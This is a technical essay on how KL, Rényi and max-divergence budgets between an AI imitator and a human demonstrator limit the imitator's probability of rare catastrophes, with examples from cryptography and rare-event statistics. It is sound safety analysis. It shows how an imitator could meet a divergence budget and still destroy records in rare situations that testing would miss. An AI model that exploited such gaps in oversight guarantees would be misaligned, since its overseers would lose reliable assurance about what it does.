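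How much this reply helps depends on how small $m$ has to be. Suppose the training data include ten thousand human transcripts from situations where the imitator might misbehave, and none ends in catastrophe. An imitator that assigns catastrophe a probability of 0.1 percent in these situations gives each transcript slightly too little probability. Correcting this would make the whole set about 22,000 times more probable, so training should strongly favor the correction. If the imitator assigns catastrophe a probability of only one in a million, the correction makes the set just 1 percent more probable, and training could easily fail to make it.

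The calculation also assumes that the dangerous situations appear in the training data. If they don't, the data give no way to distinguish the two versions, and the result depends on how the learner generalises. Cohen and Hutter expect it to generalise in a human way because that is the simpler hypothesis. But in their work on optimisers, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue that a careful Bayesian imitator in a new situation must give meaningful probability to actions the human would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out. They add that simple behaviour of this kind is fairly unlikely to appear when the imitator acts on its own, without an optimiser looking for it. "Fairly unlikely" could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, and a judge who reads a single transcript could hardly tell which.

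## KL divergence: a logarithmic improvement, in one direction only

Under a total variation budget, it makes almost no difference to the ceiling on $m$ whether the human causes the catastrophe once in a billion runs or never. The KL divergence from imitator to human does give credit for the human's caution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(M\|H) = \sum_x M(x)\,\log r(x).$$

That credit is small, because the amount a course of action adds to the KL divergence, per unit of the imitator's probability, grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the imitator's probability and the human's. A course of action that the imitator is a thousand times as likely to take as the human is adds 6.9 nats per unit of the imitator's probability, and one that it is a billion times as likely to take adds 20.7, only three times as much.

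KL also depends on the order of its arguments. Ordinary imitation training reduces the human-to-imitator KL, which averages over what the human does. A small $h$ does not tighten the bound this KL gives on the imitator's probability of catastrophe.

### From a KL budget to a ceiling

Suppose $\mathrm{KL}(M\|H) \le \varepsilon$. If we record only whether the catastrophe happened, the data-processing inequality leaves

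$$m\log\frac{m}{h} + (1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{1-h} \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

This is the binary-KL inequality. The extremal imitator attains it, so the largest $m$ that satisfies it is the exact ceiling. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) use the same step in *Fano's inequality for random variables* to derive Fano's inequality, a classical limit on how reliably anyone can tell which of many distributions produced some data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies it to a language model's rare correct answers to a hard mathematics problem, to show how far the model must move from its starting point before it answers reliably. Raising the probability of any event, including a catastrophe, from one in a billion to one half requires a KL divergence of at least 9.7 nats.

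There is no formula for the exact ceiling in terms of everyday functions, but a simple bound comes from multiplying out the logarithms. The left-hand side equals

$$m\log\frac{1}{h} + (1-m)\log\frac{1}{1-h} - \left[m\log\frac{1}{m} + (1-m)\log\frac{1}{1-m}\right].$$

The bracket is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $m$, which is never more than $\log 2$. The middle term is never negative, so we can drop it, and then

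$$m \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon + \log 2}{\log(1/h)}.$$

In the running example, with $h = 10^{-9}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives $0.703/20.7$, about 0.034. Nearly all of that comes from the $\log 2$. With a budget of zero, the imitator is a perfect copy and $m$ is $10^{-9}$, but the bound is still 0.033. The bound is a good approximation only when $m$ is near one half, where the entropy is close to $\log 2$.

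For rare events we can do much better by using $(1-m)\log(1-m) \ge -m$ instead. This turns the binary-KL inequality into

$$m\left(\log\frac{m}{h} - 1\right) \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

which loses almost nothing when $m$ is small. The solution in the running example is $m \approx 7.9 \times 10^{-4}$. At that point each unit of catastrophe probability costs about 12.6 nats, against a cost of 1 under total variation, so the ceiling is about 12.6 times lower than the 0.01 that total variation allows. It is still about 800,000 times the human's probability.

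Many people would reach for Pinsker's inequality here, because it is the standard way to convert KL into total variation. Van Erven and Harremoës include it in their survey. With total variation as defined above, it reads

$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H) \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(M\|H)/2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to 0.071, so $m$ is at most $h + 0.071$. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a tighter bound for rare events, $m \le h + \sqrt{\varepsilon/\log(1/h)}$, which holds when $h$ is below about 0.13. Another bound follows from the fact that the squared Hellinger distance never exceeds the KL divergence. The table compares these bounds at $h = 10^{-9}$.

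| Route from the budget to $m$ | Ceiling on $m$ when $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Budget that guarantees $m \le 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker's inequality | 0.071 | $2.0 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Simple bound | 0.034 | none |
| Refined Pinsker | 0.022 | $2.1 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.010 | $9.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Exact solution | 0.00079 | $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |

A developer who relied on Pinsker's inequality would aim for a KL budget about three million times stricter than necessary. Even the exact requirement is demanding, because it is only about six times looser than the total variation budget for the same guarantee.

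Gerchinovitz and colleagues also extend the inequality from single events to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a company's records that the assistant destroys. The inequality also holds on average over many pairs of distributions, so if an assistant works for a thousand companies and imitates a different person at each, we can put the average catastrophe probabilities and the average divergence into the same formula.

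### How little a more careful human helps

Aigner-Horev and colleagues work out what happens when the budget stays fixed and $h$ tends to zero. The ceiling on $m$ must then tend to zero as well, since otherwise $m\log(1/h)$ would grow past any budget. Once both probabilities are tiny, every other term in the binary-KL inequality vanishes, which leaves

$$m \;\sim\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\log(1/h)}.$$

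The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1, which does not make the formula an upper bound. At $h = 10^{-9}$ the formula gives $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$, about 40 percent below the true ceiling, so quoting it as a safety guarantee would be a mistake. The gap closes slowly and is still about 5 percent at $h = 10^{-100}$.

Halving the ceiling in the running example would require a human nearly 600,000 times less likely to cause the catastrophe. Lowering the ceiling to $10^{-6}$ without tightening the budget would require a human who causes the catastrophe less than once in $10^{4349}$ runs.

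That number also affects how much data is needed. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave open the sample size necessary for classifiers that must withstand a KL budget, but suggest that it may not be polynomial in the accuracy required. The reason is that holding the worst case below a target $t$ requires an ordinary error rate of roughly $e^{-\varepsilon/t}$, and confirming an error rate that small by counting takes exponentially many observations.

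Statisticians who study extreme events have faced the same difficulty. In *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) consider engineers who have 200 years of wind records for New York City and want to know what wind speed a skyscraper will face only once in 1,000 years. They fit a distribution to the records and extrapolate. Blanchet and Murthy ask how badly the extrapolation could fail if the true distribution lies within a given divergence of the fitted one.

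Suppose the fitted probability $h$ of exceeding a level $x$ falls like $e^{-x}$. Then $\log(1/h)$ is $x$, so under a KL budget of $\varepsilon$ the worst-case probability falls only like $\varepsilon/x$. Doubling the level from 20.7 to 41.4 makes the event a billion times rarer according to the fitted curve, but with a budget of 0.01 the worst-case probability falls only from 7.9 to 3.1 in ten thousand.

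The worst distribution for one level need not be the worst for another, but Blanchet and Murthy show that this hardly reduces the danger. Every KL neighbourhood, however small its budget, contains a single distribution whose probability of exceeding $x$ is at least a constant divided by the square of $\log(1/h)$, for all large $x$. For the exponential curve above, this distribution's tail falls like $1/x^2$, so its variance is infinite. If the fitted curve is a power law, the average can be infinite too. A smaller budget lowers the constant but does not make the tail fall any faster. Blanchet and Murthy call such worst-case averages "neither useful nor interesting", and they find that using a Rényi divergence of any fixed order above 1 limits how much heavier the tails can get.

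An imitator could have a tail like this if its possible accidents range from trivial to enormous. The human's probability of causing more than $x$ of damage might fall exponentially with $x$, while that of an imitator within 0.01 nats of the human falls only as $1/x^2$.

### Swapping the human and the imitator

Now suppose the guarantee is $\mathrm{KL}(H\|M) \le \varepsilon$. The binary inequality has $h$ and $m$ in each other's places:

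$$h\log\frac{h}{m} + (1-h)\log\frac{1-h}{1-m} \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

When $h$ is close to zero, the term for the catastrophe disappears, because $h$ multiplies it. What remains is $\log\frac{1}{1-m} \le \varepsilon$, or

$$m \;\le\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

If the human is careful enough that we can neglect $h$, this is 0.00995 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Guaranteeing $m \le 10^{-6}$ requires a budget of about $10^{-6}$, so for small budgets a bound on KL in this direction gives no better protection than a bound on total variation.

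The human's transcripts contain no catastrophes, so any probability the imitator gives to catastrophes shows up only as slightly lower probability on everything else. That reduction is the same whether the human would cause a catastrophe once in a million runs or once in $10^{100}$.

The same asymmetry appears in robotics. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a demonstrator who avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. The learner can only represent a single bell curve over steering angles. If it minimises human-to-imitator KL, it must give reasonable probability to both sides, so it centres the curve between them and often hits the tree. If it minimises imitator-to-human KL, it settles on one side and ignores the other. In the paper's experiments, methods that approximately minimise imitator-to-human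 KL copied such demonstrations more reliably.

A simplified version has three outcomes: going left, going right and hitting the tree. Suppose the human hits the tree once in a billion runs.

| Imitator | $\mathrm{KL}(M\|H)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(H\|M)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always steers left | 0.69 | infinite |
| Hits the tree in half of runs, otherwise like the human | 9.7 | 0.69 |
| Hits the tree in 1 run in 1,000, otherwise like the human | 0.013 | 0.001 |

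*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) reports that researchers often prefer imitator-to-human KL for safety reasons, because it trains imitators to avoid behaviour very different from the demonstrations. The first two rows of the table support this preference. The imitator that always steers left is repetitive but safe, and it scores far better on imitator-to-human KL than the one that keeps crashing.

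The last row is less encouraging, because an imitator that crashes a million times as often as the human has a total divergence of only 0.013 nats, which most people would regard as an excellent score. Ke and colleagues describe an arbitrarily large penalty for behaviour that is improbable for the demonstrator, and the penalty for a single crash is indeed large, about 14 nats here, but the divergence weights it by how often the imitator crashes.

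Imitator-to-human KL is also harder to measure. It averages over the imitator's own runs, so measuring it requires knowing how likely the human would have been to act as the imitator did. Some of Ke and colleagues' methods address this by assuming an expert whom the learner can consult in the situations it reaches. Recordings of the human are enough to compare imitators by human-to-imitator KL.

A bound on human-to-imitator KL does prevent the imitator from completely dropping something the human does. Suppose the human stops to ask a colleague for help in one run in 200. If $\mathrm{KL}(H\|M)$ is at most 0.01, the imitator must ask in at least about one run in 3,800. If the same bound applies to $\mathrm{KL}(M\|H)$ instead, the imitator may never ask. This matters for safety if asking for help prevents some accidents.

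However, this protection still allows an imitator to skip a safety check far more often than the human does. If the human forgets to check the backups before a deletion once in a billion runs, forgetting is a rare event like any other, and an imitator within the human-to-imitator budget can forget in almost 1 percent of runs.

### When the human would never do it

If $h$ is exactly zero and the imitator-to-human KL is finite, then $m$ must be zero too, because the KL is infinite if any course of action has positive probability under the imitator and zero probability under the human. Cohen and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring KL to total variation for keeping an optimiser close to a trusted policy.

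It is less clear that the property helps with real catastrophes. We can be certain that $h$ is zero mostly when the action is impossible, for example because the assistant's account has no permission to delete the records. The imitator works under the same restriction in the comparison, so it could not delete them whatever its divergence from the human.

If the action is possible, a human might take it by mistake, under threat, or during a breakdown, so $h$ is presumably tiny but positive. The same problem arises when the comparison is with a base policy, because language models normally compute their probabilities with a function that gives every token a positive probability. No text is strictly impossible unless someone blocks certain tokens by hand.

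With a budget of 0.01, the ceiling on $m$ is zero when $h = 0$, 46 in a million when $h = 10^{-100}$, and 4 in a million when $h = 10^{-1000}$. No experiment or record of human conduct could distinguish a probability of $10^{-100}$ from zero, so nobody can check the assumption that $h = 0$. If $h$ is instead $10^{-100}$, the imitator's probability can be 46 times the target of $10^{-6}$.

### Whole runs and rare situations

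So far the budget has applied to a whole run. Developers often quote KL per action, or per token in a language model, and the two differ by the length of the run. If the surroundings respond to both actors in the same way, the chain rule gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(M\|H) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, H(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before action $t$, and the average is over histories that the imitator produces. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of how further training changes language models token by token, includes a proof.

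An imitator with an average divergence of 0.01 nats per action therefore accumulates 10 nats over 1,000 actions. In the running example, that lets $m$ reach 0.52. A total of 1 nat allows 0.059, 20 nats allow 0.97, and at 20.7 nats the bound no longer limits $m$. Cohen and colleagues used totals of 10 and 20 nats per conversation in experiments with a language model, and they urge developers to consider the total instead of the per-token figure.

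The chain rule also shows how the total divergence can be small even when the imitator and the human differ greatly in a rare situation. Take the assistant that looks after a company's computers for a month, and suppose that someone attacks the company's backups in one month out of a million, whether the human or the imitator is in charge. During an attack, the human destroys all the records with probability $10^{-9}$, and the imitator always destroys them. In months without an attack, the imitator behaves exactly as the human would.

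During an attack, the divergence is $\log(10^9) = 20.7$ nats, as large as it can be for an event this rare. Averaged over all months, it is

$$10^{-6} \times 20.7 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-5} \text{ nats}.$$

A budget of 0.01 allows about 480 situations like this one. Human-to-imitator KL is no better for detecting the problem. It would be infinite if the imitator destroyed the records in every attack, but it is only $7 \times 10^{-6}$ if the imitator leaves them intact in one attack out of a thousand and then acts as the human would.

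The guarantee still holds here. The imitator's overall probability of catastrophe has risen by about one in a million, well within the ceiling. But that figure applies only to the mix of situations used to compute the average. If attackers discover how the imitator responds, or the company becomes a more attractive target, attacks might come every month, and then $m$ is 1. Even with no change in the mix, a billion runs would include about a thousand attacks.

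Testing would probably not reveal the flaw either. A trial of 10,000 ordinary months has about a 1 percent chance of including an attack. In the other 99 percent of trials, the imitator and the human behave identically, and the measured divergence is zero.

A stronger guarantee would cap the divergence in each situation separately. If the cap were 0.01 nats during an attack, the imitator could destroy the records in at most about 8 out of 10,000 attacks. *Sparse but Critical* analyses a rule of this kind for two language models that write a text together. At each position, the rule takes the token from the first model if that model's divergence from the second is below a threshold, and from the second model otherwise. The KL divergence of the whole text from what the second model would write is then at most the threshold times the expected number of tokens that the first model supplies.

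That rule works because we can compute the exact probability both models give to every token, in any situation. We have no such probabilities for a human demonstrator, and for an attack that happens once in a million months, there may be no demonstrations from which to estimate them.

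## Rényi divergence of finite order: a power of the human's probability

A Rényi divergence replaces the logarithm in the imitator-to-human KL with a power of the likelihood ratio. For an order $\alpha$ above 1,

$$D_\alpha(M\|H) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log \sum_x M(x)\, r(x)^{\alpha-1}.$$

At order two, a ratio of a billion counts a million times as much inside the sum as a ratio of a thousand, but only three times as much under KL. Van Erven and Harremoës show that $D_\alpha$ never decreases as $\alpha$ increases, so an upper bound on $D_\alpha$ at any order above 1 also bounds the KL divergence.

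Suppose $D_\alpha(M\|H) \le \varepsilon$. If we record only whether the catastrophe happened, the data-processing inequality leaves

$$m^\alpha h^{1-\alpha} + (1-m)^\alpha (1-h)^{1-\alpha} \;\le\; e^{(\alpha-1)\varepsilon}.$$

Neither term on the left is negative, so we can drop the second. Multiplying by $h^{\alpha-1}$ and taking the $\alpha$-th root gives

$$m \;\le\; \left(e^{\varepsilon} h\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

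The ceiling on the imitator's probability now depends on a power of the human's probability $h$. The exponent is 1/11 at order 1.1, 1/2 at order 2 and 9/10 at order 10. Near order 1 the exponent is close to zero, so the human's caution hardly lowers the ceiling. As the order grows without limit, the exponent tends to 1 and the ceiling tends to a fixed multiple of $h$.

The term we dropped is close to 1 when $m$ is small. At order two with a budget of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.01, which leaves only about 0.01 for the catastrophe's term, but the one-term bound allows that term to be as large as 1.01. Atar and Merhav (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Applications of the Logarithmic Probability Comparison Bound*, note that the bound holds with equality when the imitator's distribution is the human's conditioned on the event. The dropped term is then zero because the imitator always causes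 the catastrophe.

The table compares the one-term bound with the exact solution of the two-term inequality for $h = 10^{-9}$ and a budget of 0.01.

| Order $\alpha$ | Exponent of $h$ | One-term ceiling on $m$ | Exact ceiling on $m$ | Budget that guarantees $m \le 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | $4.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
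| 2 | 0.50 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.67 | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.90 | $8.0 \times 10^{-9}$ | $6.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | 5.4 |

The last column uses the exact solution. At order two, the one-term bound cannot guarantee a probability of at most $10^{-6}$ under any budget, because it equals $\sqrt{h}$, or $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, even when the budget is zero.

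As with KL, these results depend on the direction of the divergence. If $\varepsilon$ instead bounds $D_\alpha(H\|M)$ and $h$ is negligible, the two-term inequality reduces to $m \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$ at every order above 1. This is the same fixed limit of about 0.01 that human-to-imitator KL gives.

### Order two and the chi-squared divergence

At order two the exact ceiling has a simple formula. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the variance of $r$ over the human's behaviour, and van Erven and Harremoës give the relation $D_2 = \log(1 + \chi^2)$. For the two coins, the chi-squared divergence is $(m-h)^2 / \big(h(1-h)\big)$, so

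$$m \;\le\; h + \sqrt{\chi^2\, h(1-h)}.$$

This also follows because $m - h$ is the covariance, over the human's behaviour, between $r$ and an indicator that is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, which here are $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ and $\sqrt{h(1-h)}$.

$D_2$ also reveals a flaw that barely shows up in the KL divergence. For the imitator that destroys the records whenever someone attacks the backups, the KL divergence over all months was only 0.00002 nats, but $D_2$ is 6.9. If $D_2$ over the whole month is at most 0.01, an imitator can destroy the records in at most about 3 attacks out of 1,000, even though attacks come in only one month out of a million.

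Bounding the total Rényi divergence over a long run requires a stricter condition than bounding the total KL divergence, which is the sum of the average divergences at each action. Rényi divergences also add up when the actions are independent, but in general we need a cap on the divergence at each action in every situation that could arise. With a cap of 0.01 nats per action, the total over 1,000 actions is at most 10 nats. The ceiling on $m$ is then 0.0047 at order two and 0.000064 at order ten, compared with 0.52 for a KL total of 10 nats.

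### Which order to use

The first table makes high orders look better than they are, because a budget of 0.01 is much stricter at order ten than at order two. For example, the earlier assistant that was 20,000 times as likely as the human to destroy the records on purpose has a KL divergence from the human of 0.000036, an order-two divergence of 0.077 and an order-ten divergence of 8.5. It would meet a budget of 0.01 on KL but exceed that budget at orders two and ten.

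A fairer comparison uses the ceilings that different divergences imply for the same imitator. The earlier imitator that differs from the human only in starting the month with backups 60 percent of the time, instead of 50 percent, has a true $m$ of $10^{-9}$.

| Divergence | Value for this imitator | Ceiling on $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL, imitator to human | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
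| Rényi, order 2 | 0.039 | $6.3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Rényi, order 10 | 0.13 | $8.6 \times 10^{-9}$ |

This imitator is harmless, but only the ceilings from higher orders come close to showing it. Its ratios are never far from 1, so its divergence grows slowly with the order while the exponent of $h$ keeps improving. For an imitator with a few very large ratios, the divergence soon grows too fast for the better exponent to compensate, and some intermediate order gives the lowest ceiling. Anyone who can bound the divergence at several orders can use the lowest of the resulting ceilings.

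### Forged signatures

Cryptographers use this inequality for lattice-based schemes, whose security rests on geometric problems that seem hard even for quantum computers. The rare event here is a forged signature. A security proof compares the real scheme ($M$) with an idealised one ($H$), in which an attacker is assumed to have only a tiny probability of success.

In *Improved security proofs in lattice-based cryptography*, Bai, Langlois and colleagues call the inequality "probability preservation" and write it as a lower bound on $h$, $h \ge m^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}/e^{\varepsilon}$. An attacker who often forged signatures in the real scheme would then also forge them in the idealised one more often than the proof assumes is possible. They explain that a proof based on total variation, which cryptographers call statistical distance, works only if that distance is smaller than every success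 probability the proof has to rule out.

Bai and colleagues calculate the benefit for BLISS, a signature scheme that draws random numbers using a stored table of rounded probabilities. They require an attacker who may see $2^{64}$ signatures to have a success probability below $2^{-128}$. Each table entry then needs 207 bits of precision with total variation, 168 with KL, 79 with the max-divergence and 40 with order two. Switching from total variation to order two shrinks the whole table from 6,003 bits to 1,160.

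The comparison is somewhat unfair to KL, because the figure of 168 comes from Pinsker's inequality. The exact binary-KL inequality would lower it to about 105. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the order-two reduction is not tight. Since order two gives only the square root of $h$, ruling out real forgeries at $2^{-128}$ requires the idealised scheme to rule them out at about $2^{-256}$.

For Falcon, a signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST selected in 2022, the choice of divergence determines whether the usual proof works. Beckmann and Majenz (2026), in *Quantum Oracle Distribution Switching and Applications to Falcon and Ring Signatures*, report that the total variation in one of its steps is about $2^{-34}$, or 6 in 100 billion, which is far too large for a standard proof. Falcon's designers had set its parameters by Rényi divergence instead. Jackson and Miller (2026), in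 *Bounding the security of the FALCON signature scheme*, recount that a 2024 review found gaps in the original security argument and repaired them only for attackers without quantum access to the scheme's hash function. Both 2026 papers give proofs that cover quantum access.

Beckmann and Majenz also found a limit to the method. An ordinary attacker who makes $q$ queries to a random function sees $q$ samples, so the divergence is at most $q$ times that of one sample. A quantum attacker can query many inputs at once. Beckmann and Majenz construct a case where two quantum queries produce a particular answer with constant probability for one function and with exponentially shrinking probability for the other, although the divergence per sample stays fixed. The inequality still holds for the attacker's final answers, but the divergence between those answers can exceed the divergence per sample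 times the number of queries.

The inequality itself is well established. Verified-zkEVM's *Rényi Divergence for PMFs*, part of a library for cryptographic proofs, states it for every event as a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. *TALUS* (2026), which describes how several parties can sign jointly, uses the inequality in the same form as here. The paper adds up the divergence over all signing sessions, then chooses the order that gives the lowest upper bound on the probability of forgery.

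### Rare events under a wrong model

Engineers and statisticians reached the same inequality while asking how likely a disaster could be if a model that makes it very unlikely is slightly wrong. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, derived the bound for this purpose after observing that the standard duality between KL and exponential averages is "not useful" for rare events. Their paper and several later ones divide the Rényi divergence by an extra factor of $\alpha$, so a value of 0.01 at order two in those papers is 0.02 here.

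One of the paper's examples is a queue whose buffer may overflow. In such problems the overflow probability falls exponentially with the size of the system, while the divergence between the model and the truth grows linearly. Suppose the model gives a probability of $e^{-0.1n}$ over $n$ time steps, and the true arrivals are independent with an order-two divergence of 0.02 per step. The one-term bound is then $e^{-0.04n}$, which at 500 steps is about two in a billion. If the 0.02 per step is instead a KL divergence, the total at 500 steps is 10 nats and the ceiling is 0.21. The KL ceiling stays above 0.2 for any $n$, because the total divergence grows as fast as $\log(1/h)$.

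In another example, a particle moves at random. With no drift, the probability that it rises above level 4 within one unit of time is 0.0000633. If it also drifts upwards at a constant rate of 0.1, the probability is 0.000094. In the convention used here, the divergence is $0.005\alpha$, and the one-term bound is lowest at an order of about 44, where it gives 0.000098. KL gives a ceiling of about 0.002, and total variation gives about 0.04. The max-divergence gives no ceiling, because the likelihood ratio has no upper limit. Atar and colleagues show that the same Rényi bound holds for a drift that varies with the particle's position, provided it never exceeds 0.1 in either direction.

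*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) bounds how quickly a rare event's probability changes when a model parameter changes. The usual bound on the relative change, from the Cramér–Rao inequality, grows like $1/\sqrt{h}$ as the event's probability $h$ shrinks. For a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an event of probability $10^{-9}$ in its upper tail, moving the curve up by a small amount $s$ raises the probability by a fraction of about $6.2s$. The Cramér–Rao bound on that fraction is about $31{,}600s$, and the Rényi bound is $6.4s$. The Rényi bound also covers all equally rare events at once, so they don't need to be simulated individually.

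Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, compared the two kinds of bound and found that KL is better for ordinary events and Rényi for events below a certain probability. In the running example, the one-term bound at order two falls below the exact KL ceiling once $h$ is under about four in a million. Since $D_2$ is at least as large as KL, the exact order-two ceiling is never above the KL ceiling for the same budget, so the crossover comes from the term that the one-term bound drops. Birrell and colleagues recommend computing both bounds and taking the smaller.

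They also explain why one might prefer a finite order to a cap on the ratio. Their data set records the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries, very few of which failed early. In a model fitted to these data, the probability of early failure shrinks at some estimated rate as the lifetime approaches zero. If the true probability shrinks more slowly, the ratio of the true probability to the model's grows without limit. Any cap on the ratio would exclude this case, but a bound on a Rényi divergence of finite order can allow it.

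### Is a power of the human's probability enough?

An exponent below 1 has an obvious weakness. Dividing the one-term bound by $h$ gives

$$\frac{m}{h} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\; h^{-1/\alpha},$$

which grows without limit as $h$ tends to zero. Nor can a better proof remove this growth, because the extremal imitator attains the exact ceiling, which has the same power of $h$. With a budget of 0.01, the exact figures are as follows.

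| Human's probability, $h$ | Largest $m$, order 2 | Amplification | Largest $m$, order 10 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 3,200 | $6.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | 6.3 |
| $10^{-19}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-11}$ | 320 million | $6.3 \times 10^{-18}$ | 63 |

So no finite order can support the claim that the imitator is at most, say, ten times as dangerous as the human, whatever the human's probability. But the ceiling on $m$ itself still falls, by a factor of 100,000 at order two between the two rows. If the requirement is that $m$ stay below some fixed number, a power is enough, provided the human is careful enough to start with. With a budget of 0.01, the target of $10^{-6}$ required a human probability of about $10^{-10}$ at order two, but at order ten about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ is low enough. (If some catastrophes are far worse than others, a limit on their total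 probability may not be enough.)

Cryptographers can accept the square root because they choose both distributions. They can calculate the divergence exactly or prove a bound on it, and if they need $h$ to be $2^{-256}$ instead of $2^{-128}$, they can choose larger parameters for the scheme. A developer training a model to imitate a human can't set $h$ this way, and to lower it would have to find a more careful human or give the same one fewer opportunities to cause harm.

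## Max-divergence: a constant factor, and samplers that guarantee it

As the human becomes more careful, no Rényi divergence of finite order keeps the amplification below a fixed number. The max-divergence does, because it is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio:

$$D_\infty(M\|H) = \log \max_x r(x).$$

A budget of $\varepsilon$ means that the imitator is never more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely as the human to follow any course of behaviour. Adding up over the courses in $C$ gives

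$$m = \sum_{x \in C} H(x)\,r(x) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in C} H(x) = e^{\varepsilon} h.$$

In the running example, with $h = 10^{-9}$ and a budget of 0.01, the ceiling on $m$ is $1.01 \times 10^{-9}$. A budget of $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, is enough to guarantee that $m$ is at most $10^{-6}$. The KL budget for the same guarantee was about a million times smaller.

If no two catastrophes can happen in the same run, their separate ceilings also add up to the ceiling on the probability that any of them happens. For a thousand such catastrophes, each of which the human would cause with probability $10^{-9}$, both the sum and the combined ceiling are $1.01 \times 10^{-6}$. Under the chi-squared budget, the sum was 31 times the combined ceiling.

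As with KL and the finite orders, bounding the divergence in the other direction does not give this protection. If $D_\infty(H\|M)$ is at most 0.01 and $h$ is negligible, $m$ can still be 0.00995.

### Why nothing weaker gives a constant factor

Requiring $M(A) \le K\,H(A)$ for every event $A$, with the same constant $K$, is equivalent to requiring the likelihood ratio $r(x)$ to be at most $K$ for every course $x$. The first requirement implies the second because a single course is also an event.

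If outcomes vary continuously, single courses can have probability zero and this argument fails. Van Erven and Harremoës prove the general version using the set of all outcomes where the ratio is at least some number $a$. The imitator is at least $a$ times as likely as the human to land in that set. If the ratio can exceed $K$, choosing $a$ above $K$ therefore gives an event with an amplification above $K$.

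A developer who can say in advance exactly which courses belong to $C$ needs only a bound on the average of $r$ over $C$, which is the amplification. For the earlier assistant that sometimes destroyed a company's records, the largest ratio, 20,000, bounds the probability of catastrophe at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, while the average over $C$ gives the true probability, $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$. Ratios outside $C$ don't affect this probability, so an assistant can be harmless and still have an enormous max-divergence from the human, for example because it ends its reports with a phrase the human would use once in a trillion runs.

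The drawback is that somebody has to list the catastrophes. A cap on every course also covers the ones that nobody thought of.

### Allowing a few exceptions

Since one odd phrase can break a cap on $r$, theorists often use a relaxed form, which requires for every event that

$$m \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} h + \delta.$$

The same pair of numbers appears in differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person in the data. For a given factor $\gamma = e^\varepsilon$, the smallest $\delta$ that works is the imitator's total excess over $\gamma$ times the human's probability:

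$$E_\gamma(M\|H) = \sum_x \max\bigl(M(x) - \gamma H(x),\, 0\bigr).$$

Sason and Verdú list this as an f-divergence and note that some people call it the hockey-stick divergence, after the shape of its graph. At $\gamma = 1$ it is total variation.

The relaxed form adds a fixed term, $\delta$, to the bound, as total variation does. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the upper bound in the running example is $1.001 \times 10^{-6}$, and only a thousandth of that comes from the multiplicative part. So for rare events, $\delta$ needs to be smaller than the probability we want to rule out, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

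A KL budget implies a whole family of these pairs. Let $\varepsilon$ now be a budget on $\mathrm{KL}(M\|H)$, choose a threshold $\gamma$ greater than $e$, and split $C$ into courses with $r \le \gamma$ and courses with $r > \gamma$. The first group adds at most $\gamma h$ to $m$. In the second group, each unit of the imitator's probability costs $\log r - 1 + 1/r$ nats, which is more than $\log\gamma - 1$, so the budget can pay for a total probability of at most $\varepsilon/(\log\gamma - 1)$. Therefore

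$$m \;\le\; \gamma h + \frac{\varepsilon}{\log\gamma - 1}.$$

A higher threshold raises the first term and lowers the second. With $h = 10^{-9}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best threshold is about 92,000, which gives a ceiling of 0.00105. Sason and Verdú find the smallest constant that can multiply the KL divergence in a bound of this kind. With their constant and a threshold of about 58,000, the ceiling is 0.00079, the same as the exact solution.

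The logarithmic law follows too. With $L = \log(1/h)$ and $\gamma = 1/(hL^2)$, the first term is $1/L^2$. As $h$ shrinks, the second term approaches $\varepsilon/L$ and the first becomes negligible beside it, which leaves $\varepsilon/\log(1/h)$.

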